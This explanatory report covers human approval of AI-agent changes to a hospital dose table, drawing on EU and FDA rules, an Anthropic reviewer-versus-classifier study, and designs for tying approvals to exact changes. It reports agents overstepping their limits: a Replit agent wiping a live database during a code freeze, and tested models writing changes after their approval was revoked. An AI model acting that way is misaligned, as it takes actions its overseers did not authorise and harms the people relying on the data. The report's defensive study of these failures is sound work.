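The speakers at a November 2026 summit on AI data infrastructure agreed that people should be able to supervise, correct and override agents, "especially for consequential actions" (Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management*). To apply this principle, a hospital needs a list of which actions are consequential. For governed data, the list should include actions that involve conflicting evidence, exceptions, harm to third parties or changes to the rules.

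Suppose the manufacturer's label gives patients with liver disease a maximum of 3,000 mg and the regulator's notice gives 2,000 mg. A program can report the conflict and an agent can look for the reason, but a person has to choose the number that doctors will use in the meantime. The choice depends on whether undertreating patients would be worse than risking liver damage, and neither document settles that. The pharmacy could adopt a rule that the lower figure applies until the sources agree, and a program could then apply it, but the person who adopted the rule would have made the decision.

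Exceptions are hard to automate because they are the cases the people who wrote the rule didn't plan for. Past cases give little assurance that a program or an agent will handle the next one well. If a ward asks to exceed a limit for a month, somebody has to judge whether its patients differ from the ones the limit protects.

Patients bear the risk of a dose change but never see the proposal, so they can't object to it. Their interests can also conflict. A lower dose limit for everyone might protect a few patients with undiagnosed liver disease while leaving many others undertreated. An agent can estimate how many patients are in each group, but the hospital needs someone who can justify the choice to the patients it harms.

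Changes to the rules matter most because their effects spread. A wrong limit affects one drug, but a range rule that is too loose affects every later proposal and lets the validator pass bad ones. The same applies to the thresholds for risk tiers, the list of approved sources and the agents' permissions. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) makes this point about the confidence threshold that decides which proposals get a full review. The paper recommends giving the threshold a named owner and storing the threshold's value in every record it affects.

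A named approver can explain a decision and can lose the authority to make further ones. Naming an approver improves decisions only if that person has time to read the proposal and the power to refuse it; otherwise it only determines in advance whom the hospital will blame.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act deals with human oversight in Article 14, which covers only the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to do so must be able to:

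- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly requires that human oversight be possible. It doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it generally doesn't require the overseer and the requester to be different people. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work.

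These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July, partly because technical standards and national supervision were running late. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

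Whether an agent that drafts dose limits would count as high-risk depends partly on what its provider designed it for. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product. Under the amending regulation, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Systems meant solely for purposes such as user assistance or service efficiency don't have a safety function.

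Medicines manufacturing already has stricter rules. A factory's master production record sets out the ingredients and instructions for every batch of a drug, so, as with the dose table, one wrong number affects everyone downstream. In the US, *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals*, published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires one person to prepare each master record and sign it by hand, and a second to independently check and sign it. Only authorised staff may change the record, and a quality control unit must approve or reject any procedure or specification that affects the drug's quality.

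The regulations let automated equipment replace one of the two people in certain jobs, such as cleaning machinery, if a person checks that the equipment did the job properly. Preparing and checking master records is not one of those jobs. These rules apply to drug makers, not to a hospital's dose table, but they show that a regulator can allow automation and still require two human signatures for the record that everything else depends on.

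In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied these rules to a small maker of homeopathic products. The FDA's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), states that the company used AI agents to create specifications, procedures and master production records, and did not adequately review these documents. The company had also distributed drugs without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably gives the intended product. When inspectors raised this, the company replied that it didn't know about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

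If the company resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any AI agent output used for this work. The company had many other problems, including insects and filth in the building, so the letter doesn't clearly show how agents would affect a well-run factory. It does show why an approver needs expertise, because someone who had never heard of the missing requirement wouldn't have discovered it by proofreading the agent's documents.

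European regulators have been more cautious. The draft of Annex 22, a proposed addition to the EU's manufacturing guide, excluded language models from critical uses. According to *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?*, it allowed them in less critical work if qualified, trained staff made sure that the output was suitable. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency is reassessing the exclusion after a consultation and has scheduled a workshop on the annex for summer 2026.

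### How many dangerous commands reviewers catch

An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 gives reason to doubt the legal assumption that a person who reviews an agent's work will notice serious errors. Claude Code traditionally asked for permission before it ran a command, and Anthropic wanted to compare people who answer these prompts with the auto mode classifier.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. The classifier judged the same commands.

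The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier caught 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them caught, and the rest of this table is calculated from these figures.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

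Adding a tester to the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed; at a rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16. These commands were probably harder for people too, though the numbers are small.

Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation. Another is habit, since someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

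Ordinary users reject only 3% of permission prompts, which is unremarkable if nearly all the commands are safe, as they probably are. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. They may often do so because they want something different, not because the plan is dangerous, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans. Still, it suggests that people engage more with a whole decision than with the fortieth command needed to carry it out.

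The experiment has important limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command. Each saw only one dangerous prompt. Anthropic was also testing a product it wanted customers to adopt. The comparison leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that blocks dangerous actions by an agent. In 10,000 real actions from the company's own use, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond its user's request. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission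 to overwrite the project's history. A program should therefore check for a pharmacist's signed approval of a dose, so that a model never has to infer whether it was given.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the sessions, and people who choose auto mode may use the agent for different tasks.

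Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and the earlier post describes the classifier as no substitute for careful human review of such systems. This recommendation is compatible with the results because a person who clicks through hundreds of prompts isn't reviewing them carefully.

The experiment is a strong argument against using pharmacists to catch errors in the drug table that a program can catch. It doesn't support replacing the pharmacist with a classifier, because the test commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a limit of 3,000 mg for all patients looks sensible to anyone who hasn't read the label.

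### The case that approval adds little

Research on software teams had raised doubts about human approval well before AI agents came into use. Many companies send changes to a change advisory board, made up of managers and specialists from outside the team that wrote them. DORA, a long-running research programme on software delivery, summarises its findings in *Streamlining change approval*. Its 2019 report found that approval by outsiders slowed teams down, and found no evidence that more formal external review led to fewer failed changes.

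DORA's data also supported an explanation of how such reviews can make things worse. When approval is slow, teams release their changes in larger batches. A large batch has more ways to go wrong, and managers often respond to the failures by adding another layer of approval.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found similar evidence when it examined how financial firms manage changes to their technology. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, reports that advisory boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed. In some firms, the board hadn't rejected a single change in 2019.

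A board can have a high approval rate and still be useful. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, 3.8% of major changes in the FCA's review caused an incident, so even a perfect board would have approved most of what it saw. It matters more whether the changes the board rejected were the bad ones, and the approval rate doesn't show that. A board that rejects nothing all year is harder to defend, because automatic approval would have produced the same decisions.

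The best reply to these objections is that the value of approval depends on what people review, how often they do so and who they are. DORA itself, for example, recommends that a colleague review each change, supported by automated tests, and presents this as a way to satisfy segregation of duties. It argues against approval by distant boards, but still wants somebody other than the author to approve the change.

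People far removed from a change may not understand its effects. For the dose table, a pharmacist who knows the drug is a better approver than a hospital-wide committee that meets every two weeks. But the pharmacist needs some independence from the requester, since refusing someone in the same office may be awkward.

Frequency matters because attention runs out, as the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests. DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake because people then can't concentrate on the changes that need attention. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that effective change management was strongly associated with better availability, but sending every change to a board was not. These correlations fit the same pattern, though well-run companies may simply be better at both change management and availability.

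People review the system's presentation of a change as well as the change itself. Anthropic's engineers removed the agent's own messages from what their classifier reads, so that the agent couldn't persuade it to make a bad decision. Restoring those messages along with the tools' output made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped. People may respond differently from models, but a similar precaution takes little effort. The approver's screen should show the source passage first, then the change and its effects, and the drafting agent's reason last.

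The evidence from software only partly applies to governed data. DORA recommends light approval together with monitoring that detects failures quickly. People notice a broken website within minutes, but a wrong dose limit can sit in a table for months while doctors assume it is right. Where errors are hard to detect after a change, review before the change has to catch more of them.

### Contestable governance

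Clicking "approve" leaves no record of what the approver checked. Akhtar and Freeman propose a more demanding procedure, which they call contestable governance. It applies to metadata, the labels that record what a piece of data means.

1. Several agents with different sources put forward arguments for or against each possible answer. Each argument cites its source and has a base score between 0 and 1.
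2. A program calculates how strongly the arguments support each answer.
3. A steward, meaning the person responsible for the data, can accept, reject or modify any argument, or add a new one.
4. The program recalculates the scores after each change. When the steward finishes, it selects the answer with the highest score, and the steward authorises it.
5. The system stores the evidence, the arguments, every intervention and the result.

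The calculation lets arguments strengthen or weaken each other. Every argument starts at its base score *τ*, and the program then updates them all together ten times:

new strength = *σ*(*τ* + 0.3*S* − 0.3*A*)

*S* is the total strength of the arguments on the same side, and *A* is the total on the opposing side. The function *σ*(*u*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵘ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. An answer's margin is the total strength of the arguments for it minus the total against it.

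In their main worked case, an invented air-conditioning unit has broken down, and the steward has to record whether the cause was a drifting sensor or a loose linkage. These are the arguments about the sensor:

| Argument | Effect | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| The fault code concerns air temperature | For | 0.70 |
| A technician replaced the sensor | For | 0.65 |
| A service bulletin's title mentions sensor drift | For | 0.80 |
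| The damper, a flap that controls airflow, didn't move when commanded | Against | 0.75 |
| The bulletin covers other serial numbers | Against | 0.75 |

The first update lowers the fault-code argument from 0.70 to *σ*(0.70 + 0.3 × 1.45 − 0.3 × 1.50) = *σ*(0.685) ≈ 0.665. After ten updates, the sensor's margin is 0.907 and the linkage's is 0.839, so the program would choose the sensor.

The steward then rejects the argument from the bulletin's title, because the bulletin doesn't cover this unit. The steward adds an argument based on the technician's note that the new sensor didn't fix the fault. The sensor's margin falls to −1.016, the linkage's stays at 0.839, and the program chooses the linkage.

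P-0318 contains a similar mistake. An agent might argue for a universal limit because the label mentions 3,000 mg. The pharmacist could reject that argument because the sentence with that figure covers only patients with liver disease, and could add the dosage table as an argument against the change. An auditor reading the record a year later would see what the pharmacist had checked, which an approval alone wouldn't show.

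The scoring is the weaker half of the proposal. Akhtar and Freeman chose the base scores to illustrate the method, and they warn that the results aren't probabilities. Two of the arguments for the sensor come from the same claim record, so one piece of evidence can count twice. The scores can also mislead a reviewer. In their other example, two candidate labels for a temperature sensor had margins of 0.045 and 0.044, practically a tie between weak cases, but the software displayed them as 1.00 and 0.99.

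The procedure also leaves a gap in separation of duties. In the sample record, one steward rejects an argument, adds another and then authorises the reversed result. By the paper's formula, the rejection alone would have reversed the result. The added argument enters at 0.85, higher than any of the original arguments about the sensor. A steward who changes the outcome has helped produce it, so somebody else should authorise it.

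Both cases are illustrations using synthetic data, and Akhtar and Freeman state that nobody has measured the effect on reviewers' workload or the quality of their decisions. They also acknowledge that a good record doesn't make a decision correct. The hospital could sensibly adopt the cited arguments and the record of interventions but leave out the formula, because a pharmacist who has read the arguments doesn't need an uncalibrated score to choose between them.

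Arguing over every item would take too long, so Akhtar and Freeman suggest doing it only for doubtful cases. In their invented example, a building has 247 data points, of which 18 are ambiguous. Those 18 would get the full procedure and the other 229 a shorter review.

### Fitting the reviews into three hours

Suppose the drafting agent works through a backlog of labels and submits 400 proposals in a day. If each takes four minutes to review, the total is:

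400 × 4 minutes = 1,600 minutes ≈ 26.7 hours

At four minutes each, a pharmacist with three hours a day for this work can review 45 proposals, or about one in nine. Reviewing all 400 would leave 27 seconds for each, barely enough to open the label. The pharmacist will start approving proposals unread, and the record will look the same as if they had read every one.

Four remedies can reduce the load, but each can let something through.

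| Remedy | What it does | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Reserve individual review for changes that could do harm | A dangerous change that the tier rule classes as low |
| Grouping | Turns many edits with one cause into one decision | An edit that doesn't belong in the group |
| Sampling | Estimates the quality of a large class from part of it | Rare errors |
| Queue order | Puts the most important proposals in front of a fresh reviewer | Whatever is at the end when time runs out |

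Tiers should come first because they determine where the other remedies are safe. If 10 of the 400 proposals are high-tier, 20 are medium and 370 are low, the pharmacist could spend eight minutes on each high-tier proposal and four on each medium one. That takes 160 minutes and leaves 20 minutes for the low-tier ones.

Grouping works when many edits follow from one fact. If three manufacturers have each moved offices and 330 of the low-tier proposals update their addresses, the pharmacist has three decisions to make, which take 12 minutes at four minutes each. A program must first confirm that every edit in a group replaces the same old value with the same new one. Dose limits shouldn't be grouped like this, because each depends on its own sentence in its own label.

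That leaves eight minutes for 40 miscellaneous corrections in a class that the pharmacy has approved in advance. At 30 seconds each, the pharmacist can check a random sample of 16. If four of the 40 are wrong, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If only one is wrong, the chance is 40%. Sampling will therefore usually reveal a mistake that the agent has started to repeat, but it will often miss a single bad change. It suits minor, reversible errors, and one bad result should hold up the whole class until somebody has investigated.

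Drug makers face the same problem with ingredient deliveries, since they can't test all of the material. The US manufacturing rules base sample size partly on statistical criteria and the supplier's past quality. A manufacturer may rely on the supplier's own test report for some properties, but only if it tests the ingredient's identity itself and periodically confirms that the supplier's results are reliable. The hospital could treat an agent the same way, sampling less of its work as its record improves and more after a model update, which is in effect a change of supplier.

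Queue order determines which proposals get the pharmacist's best attention, though it saves no time. *Plant Memory*, a system that extracts facts from factory maintenance records, shows reviewers the facts with the lowest confidence first, each beside its source text (Raj, 2026). If a language model's output conflicts with the system's rules, the fact's confidence falls and it moves up the queue. Reviewers can also verify facts above a chosen confidence in bulk, which the system logs.

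Confidence would be a poor way to order proposals about dose limits, though it is reasonable for maintenance records, where one wrong fact seldom hurts anyone. The agent that drafted P-0318 misread the label without any sign of doubt, so its proposal could easily have been placed near the end of the queue or in the bulk approvals. The hospital should order proposals by tier, then by how long patients have waited for the correction, and use confidence only to break ties. Splitting the three hours into shorter sessions might also help, though Anthropic's figures don't show whether a break restores attention.

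With all four remedies, the day's 400 proposals barely fit into 180 minutes. A second signature on the ten high-tier proposals would take another 80 minutes of a colleague's time. The plan would also fail if 60 of the proposals were dose changes instead of 30, because reviewing those alone would take 240 minutes, even at four minutes each.

The hospital would then have to find more pharmacists, let some corrections wait or limit how many proposals the agent may submit. A limit is the simplest option, and it matches the agent's output to the hospital's capacity to check it. The hospital shouldn't shorten the reviews to keep up with the volume.

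### The pharmacist restores the condition

The pharmacist opens P-0318 first because it is in the high tier. The failed retention check is at the top of the impact report, above the count of 96 affected prescriptions. A revised label might justify both results, so the pharmacist consults the source.

The cited sentence begins "In patients with liver disease", but the drafting agent's reason omits that condition. With the label and the reason side by side, the pharmacist can spot the omission in less than a minute, although the drafting agent and all seven checks failed to catch it.

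Rejecting the proposal would be safe, but it would leave patients with liver disease on the old limit until the agent tried again. The pharmacist edits it instead, which creates a new proposal, P-0319. The validator and the impact program then run again.

| | P-0318 | P-0319 |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Replace the limit | Add a limit for one group |
| Patient group | All | Patients with liver disease |
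| Limit for other patients | 3,000 mg | 4,000 mg, as before |
| Retention check | Failed | Passed |
| Current prescriptions blocked | 96 (8.3%) | 11 (1.0%) |
| Risk tier | High | Medium |

The other 85 prescriptions can continue. The remaining 11 belong to patients with liver disease who are already taking more than the new maximum. The prescribing software would block them only at renewal, which could be weeks away, so the pharmacist phones the patients' doctors that afternoon. The proposal didn't call for this. The count also misses patients whose liver disease isn't in their records, and the new limit can't protect them.

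The pharmacist writes in the record that the agent dropped a condition from the label and cites the label sentence that contains it. Because the pharmacist wrote the new version, someone else must approve it. A colleague who had no part in the edit opens P-0319, reads the same sentence in the label and signs.

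## Applying exactly the change that was approved

A second pharmacist has signed P-0319, but the drug table still has only the old 4,000 mg limit. Before the commit service writes the new limit, a program could alter the proposal, somebody could correct the same row, or the second pharmacist could withdraw the signature. The service has to write the approved change once, and only while the approval still holds.

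### Keeping the write credential away from agents

The person who approved a change used to have the power to make it as well. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GitHub, where the person who approved a merge typically held the session token that authorised it. With an agent, the program that requests the merge may hold the token while a person reviews the change somewhere else. The merge can go ahead whether or not that person approves.

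Their remedy is credential confinement, in which only the program that checks approvals holds the credential. At the hospital, the database accepts writes to the drug table only from the commit service's account, and no agent or pharmacist can read that account's password.

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, describes a July 2025 incident in which nothing restricted an agent to approved changes. The agent, on the coding platform Replit, was working for SaaStr and had been told repeatedly to freeze the code. It ran a destructive command on the live database and erased records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. No technical control enforced the freeze, and the same credential gave access to both the development and live databases.

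Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest several ways to confine a credential. The commit service can use short-lived tokens, each valid for one exact change. A network rule can stop agents from reaching the database except through the service. Agents can also run in a sandbox that hides the credential and offers a single way to request a change. Ordinary coding tools often lack this isolation, because they restrict file and network access but typically run commands where the user's own credentials are accessible.

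### What an approval has to contain

Confining the credential helps only if the service can recognise a valid approval. A log entry isn't a valid approval, because it only records what happened, and a write can go ahead without any program reading it. Even if the service did read the log, "Alice approved" wouldn't show which version of the change Alice saw or which rules applied that day.

Rules in other fields have long tied an approval to the exact content approved. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, part of an EU payments regulation, requires the code that confirms an online payment to be specific to one amount and one payee, and any change to either invalidates the code. For electronic records in the US drug industry, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires each signature to be linked to its record so that nobody can copy the signature onto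 another record by ordinary means.

The second pharmacist's approval of P-0319 works the same way:

```json
{
  "proposal": "P-0319",
  "proposal_digest": "sha256:5c1e...",
  "packet_digest": "sha256:a907...",
  "impact_report_digest": "sha256:e24b...",
  "row": {"id": "D-0417", "version": 7},
  "rule_version": 31,
  "approver": "pharmacist-2",
  "issued_at": "2026-11-12T15:40:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-11-12T15:55:00Z",
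  "nonce": "7d02..."
}
```

The nonce is a random value that the commit service accepts only once. The digests tie the approval to one proposal, one evidence packet and one impact report. The same proposal could be saved with its fields in a different order, so a program puts it into a standard form before computing the digest.

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft internet standard, specifies a similar record. The approver signs with a private key that the operator of the approval system doesn't have, so the operator can't forge the signature. Whoever initiated the action must not approve it. The approver's screen must build its description from the exact action, never from a separate summary. Schrock acknowledges that no signature proves the approver understood what was on the screen.

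The draft also states, "A receipt is evidence, not authorization." The signature proves that a key registered to the second pharmacist signed this change, but not that the pharmacist still agrees or that nobody has already used the approval. The commit service has to check both just before it writes.

#### What the edit did to the digest

When the first pharmacist restored the condition about liver disease, the proposal's digest changed. The passed checks and impact report for P-0318 referred to the old digest, so neither applied to the new proposal, P-0319. For that reason, the validator and the impact program ran again, and the approval refers to P-0319.

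Bindschaedler and colleagues store separate digests of the draft, the edit and the result. A program applies the edit to the draft and confirms that it produces the result before recording the approval. An auditor can then separate the agent's work from the pharmacist's, and any later alteration invalidates the approval.

When a high-tier change needs two signatures, somebody could also combine one from Monday's abandoned attempt with one from Wednesday's attempt. Schrock's draft prevents this by giving each attempt a new random identifier and including it in everything the approvers sign.

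### The four conditions of a guarded commit

The guarded-commit design records approvals in an append-only ledger, which the program holding the credential checks before acting. At the start of each transaction, a separate program fixes the policy version and the part of the ledger that applies, so neither can change partway through. The write goes ahead only if four conditions all hold.

| Condition | What the program checks | For P-0319 |
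|---|---|---|
| Approval on the path taken | The steps that ran include the type of approval this route requires | The change took the normal route, so an emergency signature wouldn't count |
| Fixed policy version | The decision used the policy and ledger state that the transaction fixed | Rule version 31 applies throughout |
| Matching artefact | The change about to run has the digest in the approval | The service recomputes the proposal's digest |
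| Valid reuse | Any reused or automatic decision passes its own tests | The second pharmacist made a fresh decision |

The path matters because a workflow can branch. If one branch sends a change to a pharmacist and another writes it directly, an approval on the first shouldn't cover a change that took the second. The system that runs the workflow therefore records the steps, and the language model has no part in writing that record.

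The program can reuse an earlier decision for a new case, such as when a manufacturer's telephone number needs the same correction in two places. For this, the policy version must be the same, the two cases must match under a fixed comparison, and the earlier reviewer must still be qualified to decide. The program then writes a new record that points to the original decision. The record can't point to a reused decision, which prevents long chains of copies from a single approval.

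#### Evidence from replayed traces

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by replaying 271,035 recorded traces rather than deploying it live. The traces covered 33,056 code changes by agents, 236,532 translated passages and 1,447 writing suggestions. Replay reproduced the stored digest in all 252,386 traces that included the finished text or code.

This shows that ordinary records contain enough information to reconstruct what a reviewer decided on. No agent tried to get around an approval, so whether the design would prevent that is untested. In a separate test, the path condition gave the right verdict on all 999 plans, but the plans were synthetic, with faults that Bindschaedler and colleagues had inserted. None of the public traces included proof of a reviewer's credentials, so the evidence for that part of the reuse test is all synthetic.

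The replay is more informative about skipping reviews. Reusing decisions on exact matches would have avoided 0.9% of the code reviews and 16.8% of the translation reviews. Adding a rule that skipped short, supposedly low-risk translations would have avoided another 8.21% of reviews, but it also added disagreements with the original reviewers on 5.20% of all passages. About 63% of the reviews that the rule skipped would have ended differently. The ledger made the responsible rule easy to identify, but only after the fact. The hospital should turn reuse off for dose limits.

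### Commit-time authorization

An approval can be genuine and match its change exactly but still be out of date. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization, which requires a complete five-part justification for the exact change when the change is written.

| Part | Requirement | For P-0319 |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | Someone entitled to approve this exact change has done so and hasn't withdrawn | The second pharmacist's approval |
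| Current premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The row is at version 7 and the label is still the latest |
| Completed dependencies | Every step that had to come first has finished | The validator and impact program have both processed P-0319 |
| Exact binding | The requested change is the approved one | The digests match |
| Eligible path | Nobody has cancelled or replaced this route to the change | The pharmacy hasn't withdrawn the proposal |

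These facts often come from different systems. Santos-Grueiro uses a support ticket to show why looking up each one separately fails. Someone gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the new version but later revokes it. Nobody revokes approval 3.

| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Version it covers | 7 | 8 |
| Is the approval live? | Yes | No |
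| Is that version current? | No | Yes |

A program that checks each fact separately looks for a live approval and finds approval 3. It then looks for a claim about the current version and finds the one issued with approval 4. Both checks pass, so the program changes the ticket even though no live approval covers version 8.

The separate checks establish only that each part holds in some justification (∀ part ∃ *J*), but commit-time authorization requires a single justification in which every part holds (∃ *J* ∀ part). To enforce this, each system signs its fact together with the identifier of the justification it belongs to. In the example, the live approval and the current version carry different identifiers, so the program rejects the combination.

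The rule can also allow a change that a cruder rule would block. If nobody had revoked approval 4, it would be enough by itself to allow the change, even though approval 3 was out of date.

Santos-Grueiro constructed the ticket example and reports no real incident of this kind. Simpler mismatches between an approval and an action are well documented.

#### Seventeen faults in agent products

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about flaws, all now fixed, in the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed between approval and action. For example, OpenClaw could run a command on one machine using an approval given for another. In one version of Claude Code, a user could approve a plugin at a particular commit and get whatever was on a branch with the same name as the commit.

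In the other five, an approval remained valid after a change that should have invalidated it. In OpenClaw, for example, someone could rewrite a script after a user had approved it but before it ran.

Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, and the collection can't show how common such faults are. But the 12 mismatches suggest that a hospital should make sure its approvals name the whole change before it worries about rare timing problems.

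#### What agents do after an approval changes

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice when their authority changes. Five models carried out 18 tasks that wrote to local services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each task, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or altered something the approval depended on. Some agents got no signal, some got a notice, and others had a tool for checking the current status.

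| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The figures are the number of runs in which the agent completed the task by making an unauthorised change. Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused many of the requests.

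Some of the failures without a signal were unavoidable because the agents could not discover that somebody had withdrawn an approval. But their ordinary tools could have revealed 14 of the 36 changes, and GPT-5.6 Sol still made an unauthorised change in eight of those 14 cases and Sonnet in nine. The status tool helped mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 runs. Notices are worth sending, but an approval can also end just after the agent last checked.

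Measuring task success alone would hide the problem. In three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, the test revoked permission just before the first change to an account. Four of the models made the change anyway in all 12 of their runs, and the official scorer gave each run full marks because it checks only the final database.

With commit-time checks in place, no unauthorised changes went through. That result was guaranteed, because the checks and the scoring used the same rule. In coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet tried to publish to production after losing approval. When the service refused, they published to a separately approved staging area in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. A refusal needn't leave an agent stuck if it has a permitted alternative, though here the task instructions had named the fallback.

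The checks added too little time for a pharmacist waiting for a dose change to notice. Compared with a direct authorisation check, Santos-Grueiro's program added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the first stage and, on average, less than a millisecond to the complete process, which took 47 to 57 milliseconds.

### Writing P-0319

The commit service checks the approval and writes the limit in a single database transaction:

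1. It locks the drug's row and confirms that it is still at version 7.
2. It recomputes the proposal's digest and compares it with the approval.
3. It confirms that the approval is live, that its nonce is unused, and that the approver neither requested nor edited the proposal.
4. It marks the nonce as used, adds the limit for patients with liver disease, creates version 8 of the row and writes the log entry.

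If any step fails, the database cancels them all.

Checking just before the write would not be enough. In one of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, the approval and the ticket belonged to different services, and two of the methods tested rechecked both before writing. When the approval was revoked after the recheck, both methods still made the change in all 15 runs. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) requires either that the check, the use of the permit and the irreversible action happen in one trusted transaction, or that the receiving system redeem the permit before it acts.

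#### When the row has moved to version 8

Suppose somebody lowers the general limit from 4,000 mg to 2,500 mg just before the commit, creating version 8. Adding the approved 3,000 mg limit for patients with liver disease would now give them a higher maximum than everyone else, even though the label still supports that limit and the approval is only minutes old.

The commit service rejects the change and returns the current row with a new draft for the pharmacists to consider. Validation, impact analysis and approval then start again. UT Austin advises never extending the old approval to cover the new draft, however small the difference looks.

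Changes approved together can cause the same conflict. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, all five models submitted two writes to one ticket, both approved at version 7. The first write advanced the ticket's version, so the second write's approval no longer applied. LangChain, a framework for building agents, applied both writes, while the protected version refused the second. This is another reason to keep edits that depend on each other in one proposal.

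The service needs to track versions of the specific facts each approval depends on. When Santos-Grueiro tied approvals to a counter for the whole service, the protected systems refused all nine harmless cases in one test because something unrelated had changed. With approvals tied only to the relevant facts, all nine went through. Similarly, if the service kept one version number for the whole drug table, correcting a telephone number would cancel a dose approval.

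#### Single use, expiry and withdrawal

The first write advances the version number, which prevents most attempts to use an approval twice. The nonce prevents the rest, such as reuse after a restored backup returns the row to version 7.

The example approvals from UT Austin and Schrock's draft both expire after 15 minutes. That suits a hospital where the commit service acts as soon as the pharmacist signs. If the service is down for an hour, the pharmacist has to review the change again, but that is a small inconvenience compared with leaving an approval valid overnight.

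If the second pharmacist withdraws approval before the transaction, the service refuses the write. After the transaction, withdrawing approval has no effect, so the hospital has to undo the change. This cutoff is clear only when approvals and doses are in the same database.

When the approvals and the drug data are in separate systems, Santos-Grueiro's design uses a reservation, a short-lived permit for one exact change. The approval system issues the reservation and the drug database uses it up. A reservation can outlast the approval behind it. If it lasts for a time *τ* and each system's clock is within *ε* of the true time, the write can happen up to *τ* + 2*ε* after issue. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, the change could be written up to about 10.002 seconds after issue, even if the approval had been withdrawn in the meantime.

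Shortening the reservation reduces that risk but can make the system unusable. In one test of an overloaded system, the median delay between issuing a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds, so almost all 100-millisecond reservations expired before they could be used. The hospital doesn't have that much traffic, so its reservations could last a few seconds.

### When the outcome is unknown

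Within one database, a crash leaves either the whole change or none of it. If the connection fails before the commit service gets a reply, the service can look up the nonce. If the nonce has been used, the limit is in the table.

Other systems are harder. If the hospital also sends its limits to infusion pumps, a pump server might apply the new limit, but its reply might get lost. Treating silence as failure is risky. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) illustrates this with a reimbursement email. If the first email went out but the confirmation got lost, sending it again creates a duplicate. Issuing a new approval is no safer, because the first email may be delayed and arrive later.

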